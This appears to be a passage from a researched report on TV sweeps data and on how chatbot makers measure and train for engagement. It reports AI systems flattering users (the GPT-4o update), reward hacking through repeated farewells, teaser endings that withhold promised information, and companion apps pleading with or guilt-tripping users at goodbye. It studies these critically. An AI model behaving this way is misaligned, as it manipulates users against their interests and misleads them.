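The Parents Television Council, a conservative group that campaigns against sex and violence on television, has produced many counts of what networks show during sweeps. The Associated Press (2003) reported that the council had found 534 violent incidents in prime time in the first two weeks of the November 2002 sweep, 83% more than the 292 it had found in the same two weeks of 1998. Incidents involving guns or other weapons rose from 67 to 156.

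Both counts come from sweeps, so they compare 1998 with 2002 and leave out the ordinary weeks of either year. The council's figures are equally consistent with two ordinary weeks in October 2002 containing 534 violent incidents, which would mean there was no spike during sweeps, or 300, which would mean the spike was very large.

The examples in the Associated Press story also suggest that stunts do not explain the increase. They come from *CSI*, *Boomtown* and *Charmed*, weekly series that also aired outside sweeps. *CSI* had become the most popular programme in the country between the two counts, and CBS had already made a spin-off. Some of the increase may reflect a fashion for forensic dramas.

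The council also counted sexual content in the November sweeps of 1998, 2000 and 2002, and this time the numbers fell. CBS News' *Networks Emerging From Blue Period?* reports a drop of 9% in the first hour of prime time and 12% in the second between 1998 and 2002. This drop does not prove that sweeps made television more restrained, just as the violence figures do not prove that sweeps made it more sensational.

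Larger samples have the same limitation if they come only from sweeps months. The Parents Television Council's *PTC Urgently Calls on Congress to Protect Kids from Harmful Media Content* (2019) draws on 1,319 episodes from the November, February and May sweeps of 2007–08 and 2017–18. This sample can show much about how television changed over ten years, but not how sweeps months differed from the rest of the year.

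The Parents Television Council (2015) also sampled other weeks for a report on profanity, which compared the first two weeks of the 2005 and 2010 autumn seasons. Those weeks can't serve as the missing baseline for the sweeps counts, because the report measured swearing and because networks promote their new programmes heavily at the start of a season.

Campaigners still made the stronger claim. A column by the council's founder, Townhall's *Men Are Going to Strike Back* (2009), calls violence a staple of network television during sweeps. It cites a council study of violence against women, which found a 120% increase in scenes with female victims between 2004 and 2009. The claim about sweeps may be true, but the study doesn't support it because it again compares years, not sweeps with other periods.

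### Whether sensation attracted viewers

Stations had a financial reason to try stunts, but the Project for Excellence in Journalism argued that the stunts didn't work. Its 2000 report states that the surest way for a newscast to lose its lead-in audience is "easy gimmicks — eye candy, ratings stunts and hype".

The evidence for that statement is indirect, because nobody counted stunts. It comes from the 28-station comparison of grades and lead-ins described earlier, in which only two stations with a "C" or lower added viewers. A newscast earned a high grade by covering many subjects, using several well-informed sources, presenting more than one point of view and explaining how a story affected local people. Presentation had very little effect on the grade, so a frightening sweeps report on tap water could score well if the reporter interviewed the right experts, and a dull newscast with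 no stunts could score badly.

The project's 2002 report lists grades and lead-in figures for 53 newscasts. Of the 34 with an "A" or "B", 26 had a larger audience than the programme before them, compared with only 7 of the 19 with lower grades. The time of the newscast accounts for part of this difference. All 11 newscasts at six in the evening gained viewers, and all had an "A" or "B". At eleven at night, when many people go to bed, all 10 newscasts in New York, Los Angeles and Miami lost viewers, and 7 of them had a "C" or "D".

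A fairer comparison uses only the 26 newscasts that started at ten. Of these, 11 of the 16 with high grades gained viewers, compared with 5 of the 10 with lower grades. The high-graded newscasts still did better, but the gap is now small enough to be due to chance.

The project's ratings results were mixed from the start. In its first year, the project graded 61 stations in 20 cities. Pew Research Center's *Local TV News Project 1998* (1999) reports that the highest-scoring stations were more likely to succeed in the ratings than to fail, but the lowest-scoring stations were just as likely to succeed. Stations in the middle did worst.

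The same pattern appeared after three years. Ratings were rising at 64% of "A" stations and half of "F" stations, compared with 33% to 37% of stations with grades in between. Only about 10% of the 146 newscasts had an "A" and 7% had an "F", so these figures amount to roughly nine stations out of 14 and five out of ten. In 2000 alone, ratings rose at six of the ten best stations and six of the ten worst, but four of the worst were losing viewers, compared with two of the best.

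By 2002 the advantage of the "A" stations had shrunk. The project's final report gives these percentages of stations that were improving on each measure:

| Quality grade | Ratings, 1998–2002 | Share, 1998–2002 | Key age groups, 2001–02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 47% | 52% | 40% |
| B | 41% | 40% | 33% |
| C | 39% | 43% | 19% |
| D | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| F | 38% | 38% | 0% |

The "A" stations come first in every column, but in ratings they were only nine percentage points ahead of the "F" stations. In the last two years, "B" stations had the best ratings trend in 2001 and "D" stations had the best in 2002. The 2002 result is less reliable because only six newscasts had a "D" that year, and three of them were in Albuquerque.

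The project's researchers responded by asking whether ratings still captured commercial success. They added two measures, how well a newscast kept its lead-in audience and how well it did with viewers aged 18 to 54, and both favoured the better newscasts. Advertisers cared about age groups, so this was reasonable to check. But researchers who try more measures after the first one weakens are more likely to find one that supports their case.

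A station's grade could also depend on what happened during the two weeks of taping. In the 2002 report, the project criticised WLTX in Columbia, South Carolina, because 40% of its stories were arranged events with no reporter present. The station's general manager said in TV Technology's *News You Can Lose* that two of its main reporters had left for Los Angeles just before the survey began.

All these results are correlations, and the cause could run in the other direction. A station with a growing audience earns more and can hire more reporters, which would raise its grade. The project also used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature contributes, and found that newscasts with more original reporting and better-informed sources kept more of their lead-in audience. But a regression can't rule out this reverse explanation.

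Another reason the project's data can't settle whether sweeps stunts paid is that its ratings trend covered 12 consecutive Nielsen books, or three years of sweeps. Suppose a station's stunts raise every one of those ratings from 9 to 10. The trend is flat, because the first book got the same lift as the last, and the project would record no success. Yet the station could charge for the extra point, which was worth $39,000 a quarter at the prices in the earlier example. A trend can show whether a style of news builds an audience over several years, but sweeps stunts were meant to raise one month's rating above what it would otherwise have been, and a trend can't show whether they did.

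Stunts may also have worked at first and then lost their effect. In its report on the project's fourth year, the Pew Research Center (2001) observed that gimmicks which had once seemed to lift ratings no longer did, now that every story seemed "shocking". A station that advertises a hidden danger may take viewers from its rivals, but if every station in the city does so each November, each may need the stunt just to keep the audience it had. The project didn't test this, but it would explain why stations kept running stunts that no longer brought any visible gain.

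Pacific Standard's *Local News* quotes two of the project's researchers, Belt and Just, who pointed out that local news had lost viewers despite years of crime stories and increasingly sensational storytelling. They acknowledged that television in general was losing viewers too. Without knowing how a less sensational newscast would have done in the same years, it is impossible to say whether sensationalism sped up the loss, slowed it or made no difference.

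The project's most useful finding for news directors may have been that tabloid success was hard to copy. It found that good newscasts with rising ratings shared habits such as airing more local stories and more investigations. The only shared habits it found among low-quality newscasts with rising ratings were ones that helped any station, such as running longer stories and relying less on anonymous sources.

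## How chatbot use is measured, paid for and fed back into the model

A television station earns more when more people watch its commercials, and reaching the extra viewers costs it nothing. A chatbot maker pays for the computing behind every reply, so heavier use can raise its profits or its losses, depending on who pays for the chatbot and how.

### Subscriptions, advertisements and the cost of a reply

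OpenAI offers a free version of ChatGPT and sells subscriptions at several prices. In January 2026 it announced it would test advertisements in the free version and in Go, a new tier at $8 a month. The Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscriptions would have none (Willison, 2026).

ChatGPT began showing advertisements in February. By late August, ad sales were running at $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and more than 1 billion people were using ChatGPT each week. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales on 30 November. These rates project recent sales over a full year, so the latest one may reflect a seasonal peak. OpenAI expects about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026, and advertising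 would supply less than a tenth of that even at the holiday rate.

$2 billion comes to about $2 a year for each of ChatGPT's weekly users, although many of them see no advertisements. A Go subscriber pays $96 a year. For now, OpenAI gains far more when a free user starts paying than when one sends a few more messages.

That could change if advertising keeps growing. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers were using the system in October, up from 20,000 in late August, and that OpenAI wants the revenue to help cover its AI costs. But MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion figure, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn about poor results.

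Television advertisers bought an estimated number of viewers, whereas ChatGPT's advertisers buy a place in a particular conversation. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model works out what the user wants from several turns of the conversation before the system auctions the ad space. A longer conversation gives the model more information and probably creates more chances to show an advertisement. But an advertiser may pay most for a short conversation with someone about to buy a mattress, so advertising doesn't reward long conversations as directly as it rewarded high television ratings.

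The cost of computing gives a chatbot's maker a reason to discourage heavy use. Suppose, for illustration, that each reply costs the maker half a cent. Leaving advertisements aside, a Go subscriber's $8 covers 1,600 replies a month, or about 53 a day, and the maker loses money on anyone who asks for more. At the same cost, $2 a year in advertising revenue would cover only 400 replies. High prices don't remove the problem. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month Pro subscriptions because people used them more than it had expected.

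On these numbers, the most profitable subscriber finds the chatbot useful enough to renew every month but doesn't use it much. A company chasing short-term profit might want its chatbot to keep conversations brief. OpenAI still has reasons to want more use. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe OpenAI as under great pressure to justify its $500 billion valuation, partly by constantly increasing the number of people who use ChatGPT and pay for it.

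### What the makers say they are aiming for

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that its goal "isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." It added that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful.

These statements are compatible, because someone who opens ChatGPT for two minutes every morning adds almost nothing to the total time spent but has perfect retention. OpenAI argues that people come back to a product that helps them, and eventually subscribe. But people also return out of habit or loneliness, and a count of returning users includes them along with those who got good advice last time. Return is probably a better sign of usefulness than time spent, though an imperfect one.

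When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers and said that it did not optimise for time spent. Reece (2026), a blogger, replied that a company earning money from advertisements will find it hard not to optimise for more of them. In a March update on the advertising trial, OpenAI (2026) reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said that users rarely dismissed the advertisements. These results are evidence about whether the advertisements annoyed people, but they do not show whether the advertising business will gradually change ChatGPT's replies.

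Other makers' goals for engagement differ with the kind of chatbot they offer. In its January 2026 constitution for the chatbot Claude, Anthropic wrote that it wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about the user's wellbeing is. Meta runs a general assistant but also lets people create AI characters to talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) states that the goal for these characters is to improve engagement. Chai Research makes an app for chatting with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. Its paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) calls engagement and entertainment the critical property for a company to optimise in a social chatbot.

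People who open an app to chat with a fictional pirate want entertainment, and the length of the conversation is some evidence that they got it, so an aim of this kind isn't sinister in itself. Length is much weaker evidence that an assistant has helped someone who asked about a tax form.

### Choosing between versions by A/B test

An engagement metric can affect a chatbot even if the maker never uses it in training, because the maker can A/B test several versions and release the one that scores highest on that metric.

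With enough users, such a test can detect very small differences. Suppose each of two groups has a million users and about half of them return the next day. The standard error of the difference between the two return rates is

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000,000) = 0.0007, or 0.07 percentage points.

A difference usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error, which here means 0.14 points. The chatbot maker has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 0.2 points, such as a slightly warmer greeting bringing back one more user in 500. In the earlier example with 400 diaries, the standard error of the gap between two newscasts was 2.2 points, about 30 times the chatbot maker's, so the station couldn't tell whether its November special had gained it a point.

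The test doesn't show why a version won. If one version happens to flatter people, and flattered people return slightly more often, the maker may select for flattery even though nobody proposed it. Television stunts, such as a wedding or a report on tap water, had to be planned by somebody.

Nie and colleagues describe in unusual detail how Meta makes this choice. Meta typically sends 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one for a week. It then compares *breadth*, the average share of days on which a user was active, and *depth*, the amount of activity among users who did anything at all. Between August 2024 and April 2025 Meta deployed eight new models, seven of which improved on the current one. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. These are relative changes, so an 8.8% rise in breadth would take a group from an average of two active days a week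 to about 2.2.

### Training a chatbot on what users do

A maker can also reward engagement during training. Most makers combine several reward scores, and the weight on each affects which replies win.

Take two replies to the same question. Reply A scores 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for engagement. Reply B is a little less accurate but more appealing, and it scores 0.7 and 0.6. If the weight on quality is 1 and the weight on engagement is *w*, the totals are

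A: 0.8 + 0.2*w*

B: 0.7 + 0.6*w*

B wins once *w* is above 0.25. (If the two weights have to add up to 1, B wins once the weight on engagement is above 0.2.) The threshold is the gap in quality divided by the gap in engagement, 0.1/0.4. If the replies scored 0.80 and 0.79 for quality, the threshold would fall to 0.025.

A small weight on engagement determines which reply is favoured when two are close in quality, but not when one is much better. Training involves a great many close comparisons, so if the more engaging reply is usually the more flattering one, the chatbot will learn to flatter. The quality scores also contain errors, so some replies that score about the same actually differ more in quality.

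Chai Research tried an early version of this. Irvine and colleagues started with GPT-J, a small language model by today's standards, and trained it further on novels. They then trained a reward model on records from Chai's app, so they didn't need to pay raters. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user sent another message and bad if the conversation ended there. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one the reward model scored highest. This lengthened conversations by up to 70%.

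The more revealing experiment compared three things the reward model could predict. Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared it with the same chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
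| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention. Avoiding replies that people disliked hardly changed conversation length but brought back about twice as many extra users. This supports OpenAI's distinction between time spent and return. "Engagement" is therefore too vague a name for what a maker is training for, since different chatbots can score best on different engagement metrics. The paper is unfinished, with an X in place of some results, and it did not measure whether users were better off.

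The study also shows how computing requirements and delays limit this kind of optimisation. Chai kept to four candidates. Choosing among 16 instead lengthened conversations by a further 13.6% but needed four times as much computing, and adding one second before each reply shortened conversations by 3%.

Meta went further by changing the chatbot itself. Users of its general assistant, Meta AI, can press on a reply to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, but they do so for only about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose the heart as a training signal partly because it correlated with user retention. New users who gave hearts to a ten-percentage-point higher share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

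They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts. The researchers then trained three otherwise identical chatbots. Each had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. (Meta applied each score to its own set of prompts, so the weights set how hard each aim pulled and did not decide single contests as in the example above.)

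In a live test with at least a million prompts for each chatbot, the weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered the average helpfulness score by 4%. The weight of 0.3 raised the rate of hearts by 28% and lowered the helpfulness score by 16%. The safety score also fell. The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

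The 28% increase is large enough to be convincing. The 9.7% increase is less certain, because its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 19%, and that interval assumes every prompt is independent. One user can leave many hearts, so the margin of error is probably wider, just as repeated ratings from the same diary homes gave less information than their number suggested.

The chatbots trained to earn hearts also said goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The word appeared in 0.72% of replies from the chatbot with no weight on hearts, 2.0% with a weight of 0.1 and 2.8% with a weight of 0.3. The chatbot with the 0.3 weight sometimes repeated its farewell turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means that a model raises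 its score in a way its makers didn't intend. Both heart-trained chatbots also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one with no weight on hearts.

Training pushed Meta's chatbot towards whatever had earned hearts, including ending the conversation. This habit is nearly the reverse of the hinting last lines that some chatbots use to keep people talking, so engagement metrics do not always push chatbots towards endless conversation.

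A further difficulty is that a chatbot's test scores can rise while its users engage less, as happened with Meta's character chatbots. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on paid raters who judged which replies were more engaging, and supplemented their judgements with the behaviour of real users. The reward model scored the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from the public, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testers. When Meta released this version to users, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. The model had also begun to overuse emojis. Meta concluded that it had optimised too hard for the reward model's scores and decided to keep a new version's win rate on this measure below 65% in future.

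Goodhart's law applies twice, because the reward model's score was a proxy for engagement, and engagement was a proxy for what the user got out of the conversation. Meta could detect when the score stopped tracking engagement, because the next A/B test measured engagement directly. No comparable test would have shown when engagement stopped tracking what users got out of the conversation, so a version that raised engagement by making people dependent would have counted as a success.

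Optimising for engagement brought some improvements that users plausibly wanted. The share of replies in which characters broke their creators' instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth. Needless refusals on public conversations fell from more than 20% to less than 5%. But other abilities declined. The seventh version scored 50.5% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the original Llama model.

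Makers can add safeguards to this kind of training. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a chatbot trained on a mix of user behaviours that includes signs of therapeutic progress, so that retention alone never earns a reward. The researchers would have stopped the experiment if distress or complaints had risen. They acknowledge that the same method would work for a company that wanted only engagement.

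### Features and written instructions

A maker can act on its figures without retraining the model, by adding a feature or rewriting the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before the user's first message. Letting users ask Meta's characters for images raised breadth by 1.7%. In the next version, the characters also sent unrequested images, and breadth rose by a further 2.1%. That version included other changes, but Nie and colleagues call the unrequested images the main source of the gain.

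Features can also reduce use. In August 2025 OpenAI added a pop-up to ChatGPT that asks users during long sessions whether it is a good time for a break. The company planned to keep adjusting when the reminders appear. Their effect on use will depend on which figures the company uses to make those adjustments.

### GPT-4o and the update that flattered

The best-documented case of user feedback changing a major chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some anonymously.

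In early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, OpenAI hired an audience-measurement firm, which it later bought, to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told reporters that this was controversial among colleagues who cared about impressive research and didn't see why the number of users mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back had become an important measure of success.

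That month OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o and picked a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety tests. They then ran A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred the replies of a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI also gave HH to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what it calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels. A member of the team told the reporters that HH seemed off because it was too quick to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly. The team opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. But OpenAI's launch checks included no formal test for it, so the company had to weigh the staff's impressions against good numbers, and it gave the numbers more weight.

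OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt to tone the model down. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to ChatGPT's memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In the worked example,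 this corresponds to a weight on approval large enough for reply B to win.

The company also admitted that some of its expert testers had found the model slightly off, and that it had launched anyway because the users in the A/B test liked it. It called this the wrong decision. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH had brought people back more often. Neither of the company's accounts mentions this, though the May account lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure.

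User feedback was used in both training and testing. Thumbs-up ratings helped make the model flattering during training, and the A/B tests, which measured whether users approved and came back, did not catch this. A check that uses the same kind of evidence as the training is likely to share its faults. The people doing the vibe check noticed the problem because they were looking for something other than approval.

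The case is weaker evidence about retention. HH had several new features, including a better memory, and any of them could have brought people back. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it hasn't published an experiment that removes only the thumbs-up reward. It is fair to conclude that rewarding approval probably made ChatGPT more sycophantic and that good usage figures contributed to the decision to release the update. It is still unknown how much flattery alone increases daily return visits.

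The rollback didn't end the problem, because the restored version, GG, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had been annoyingly sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it was better than older versions at mathematics, science and programming. Hill and Valentino-DeVries link ChatGPT's behaviour that spring and summer to serious harm to a small minority of users.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good. In August it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less likely to validate whatever users said. Some users found it cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with people. The memo, written only two months after OpenAI had said it took note of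 return visits, set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

A target for daily users doesn't prove that OpenAI made its chatbot worse to reach it, and the company later retired GPT-4o, on 13 February 2026, despite protests from its most attached users. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used the model every day (Fortune, 2026), so retiring it put little of the company's traffic at risk.

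### A rewarded habit that spread

The GPT-4o update affected everyone because OpenAI had trained the default model on general feedback. OpenAI's experience with goblins suggests that a maker may not easily avoid this by rewarding an engaging style only where people have asked for it, such as in a companion or a playful personality.

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT spoke to them in an oddly familiar way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in its replies and "gremlin" 52% more common. OpenAI thought little of this until GPT-5.4, which mentioned the creatures even more often.

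ChatGPT's mentions of goblins were concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many per reply as in the rest. OpenAI compared the model's replies to the same tasks during training. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to those without.

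OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as mentions of goblins became more common with those instructions during training, they also increased without the instructions, in almost the same proportion. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward favoured playful replies, some of which happened to mention goblins, and the model produced more such replies. Some of the model's replies then became training examples for later models, which picked up the habit even where no Nerdy reward applied.

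The goblin case involved no engagement metric, and unneeded mentions of goblins do little harm, but a more consequential style could spread in the same way. If a maker rewards warmth and reassurance in conversations with an artificial friend, some of that reassurance may turn up when a user asks for an honest opinion of a business plan. This is an inference from the goblin case, and flattery might spread more or less easily than a favourite word. Flattery would certainly be harder to find, because OpenAI could search its records for "goblin", but no single word identifies a reply that is slightly too kind.

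OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting but mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had without that setting. The company resorted to a written instruction to keep the creatures out of responses from Codex, its programming assistant.

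## What chatbots do to keep people talking

People who suspect chatbots of prolonging conversations usually point to replies that end with a teaser, emotional pleas when the user says goodbye, and flattery. Researchers can test whether these behaviours keep people talking by randomly assigning users to receive replies with or without them. It is much harder to find out whether a maker's engagement metrics produced the behaviours, because training on people's approval, or on human writing, could produce them too.

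### Teaser endings

A *teaser ending* is a closing line that hints at withheld information to get the user to send another message. On 7 March 2026, ChatGPT users compared examples on Reddit. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* reproduces one that followed an answer about the wolf cut, a shaggy, 1970s-inspired haircut. It warned of a "very specific mistake" by stylists that could ruin the cut, without naming it. Another offered to reveal a "life changing hack" that took three minutes. Some users reported that ChatGPT never produced the promised information, and within two days people had posted several guides to stopping the teasers.

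On 16 March OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, one of the models behind ChatGPT. In a one-sentence entry in its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company promised a better follow-up tone and less "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…" and "If you want…". This confirmed that the model used such phrasing, but OpenAI did not say why. It did not respond when MediaCat UK asked for comment.

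"If you want…" can also introduce an ordinary offer, such as to write a packing list, which tells the user what another message will bring. The wolf-cut user had to send another message to find out what the chatbot was offering. Counting the two together would exaggerate the amount of teasing.

*Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a blog post by someone about to join the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, counts offers of further help separately from teasers. The writer sent 864 requests from a standard test set to eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with no system prompt. GPT-5.4 mini offered further help in 70.6% of its replies and Gemini 3 Flash in 6.3%, but no model produced a teaser. The program that sorted the replies flagged three as teasers, but the writer read and reclassified them. The writer also asked GPT-5 models how to rake a yard, a question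 that had often produced teasers on ChatGPT's website, and got none in 450 attempts. If 1% of such replies contained teasers, the chance of seeing none would have been about 1%.

On the website, the same question still produced teasers on 16 March but not on 17 March. The writer concludes that the cause was probably a change to ChatGPT's system prompt, which OpenAI could add to several models at once and remove just as quickly. OpenAI had made a change this way in January, when it rewrote the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational.

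The test did not run the same models with ChatGPT's actual system prompt, which would show whether the teasers come back. The models that OpenAI sells to developers may also differ from those on its website. The evidence that several models began producing teasers at the same time comes from the dates of posts on X, and the writer admits that it is speculative.

A system prompt would explain how the teasers got into ChatGPT but not why. Somebody at OpenAI may have wanted the chatbot to suggest useful next steps, or to get more messages from users. MediaCat UK noticed that the complaints followed the release of GPT-5.4 and wondered whether that model's ability to handle long conversations was responsible. But OpenAI advertised GPT-5.4 as doing work with "less back and forth", which doesn't fit well with an aim of lengthening conversations. MediaCat UK also suggested that ChatGPT had learned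 to write teasers because people in tests had replied to them, which is possible, but nobody has shown it.

Television newscasts use the same device when they advertise a later item before a commercial break. *Dallas* used it on a larger scale when it left viewers wondering for eight months who had shot J.R. Both create an *information gap*, a difference between what people know and what they want to know. A newscast can show only one item at a time, so it has to postpone some, and viewers may find it useful to hear what is coming. A chatbot, however, could have named the stylists' mistake in the same reply.

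A newscast usually also has the advertised item ready. A language model writes its replies in order, so it writes the teaser before the promised fact and may have no such fact to offer. This would explain why some users asked for the secret and got nothing.

### Pleas at goodbye

A hook is most useful to a chatbot's maker when the user is about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied that moment in companion apps, which offer artificial friends, partners and fictional characters.

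Many people say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing it. Researchers searched real conversations for 60 parting phrases and found at least one in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. Among the longest conversations, the share could exceed half. An app can therefore often detect that an engaged user is about to leave.

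The researchers then tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and sent a goodbye from a prepared list. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative, with 200 replies from each app:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
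| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is an average that excludes Flourish; the average across all six apps is 31%. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but no human users took part in this test.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested the user was leaving too soon, as a human friend might. Others claimed to need the user, pressed for an answer or described physically holding the user back. Replies that promised something for staying, such as a selfie, made up 15.5% of the manipulative replies, or about 58 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps that used manipulation.

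To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to send a goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then end the conversation with a button or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

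| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Extra time | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| "No, you're not going" (grabbing the user's arm) | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
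| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

All five tactics kept people talking, and the promise of "one more thing" worked best by far. Participants who received it sent more than 15 times as many further messages as those who got a plain farewell, though the messages averaged only about five words.

De Freitas and colleagues also asked participants how they felt when they read the reply, and estimated how much of the extra conversation each feeling explained. Curiosity explained part of the effect of "one more thing". Anger explained some of the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not the extra time, which suggests short, irritated answers. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the extra conversation. The researchers had doubted that guilt would matter after a single short conversation, and it might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for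 a year.

The transcripts fit these results. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. Participants repeated that they were leaving in about three-quarters of them and answered politely in 43%. Everyone who was promised one more thing showed curiosity, often by asking what it was. One participant whose arm Jessie had "grabbed" replied "weirdo". An engagement metric would count that message the same as a question from someone enjoying the conversation.

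Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared 5-minute and 15-minute chats. The hook worked equally well after both, so it doesn't seem to depend on building a relationship first.

The experiment's design probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. Participants had to write back if they wanted to hear the "one more thing", whereas a plain farewell needed no reply. The experimenters had told them to say goodbye, so they hadn't decided to leave themselves, and few can have had anything urgent to do next. They also rated their curiosity after the extra conversation, when those who had stayed might have inferred from staying that they had been curious. Even so, the design is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

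People recognised the promise of one more thing as more manipulative than a plain farewell, but it didn't make them significantly more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it or hold the company liable. They were more inclined to do all three when the chatbot pretended to grab the user's arm or pleaded to be needed. A company that tracked cancellations and complaints might therefore remove the cruder tactics and keep the most effective one.

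These experiments show that manipulative goodbyes raise engagement, but not that engagement metrics produced them. The researchers point out that all the apps except Flourish sold premium features, and that three of them showed advertisements. Flourish, which is run by a public benefit corporation, never used manipulative goodbyes. But Flourish offers a single wellness companion, whereas several of the other apps host huge numbers of characters, many of them written by users. If a character is a jealous boyfriend who won't let the user leave, its creator may have intended that behaviour.

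A known interest in engagement did not predict which apps manipulated users most. Chai's researchers had published a method for rewarding a chatbot when the user sends another message, yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five apps that used any. This weakens the case for blaming engagement training, although Chai may have changed its methods by the time of the test, and its rivals may train harder for engagement without publishing the details.

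### What flattery does to people

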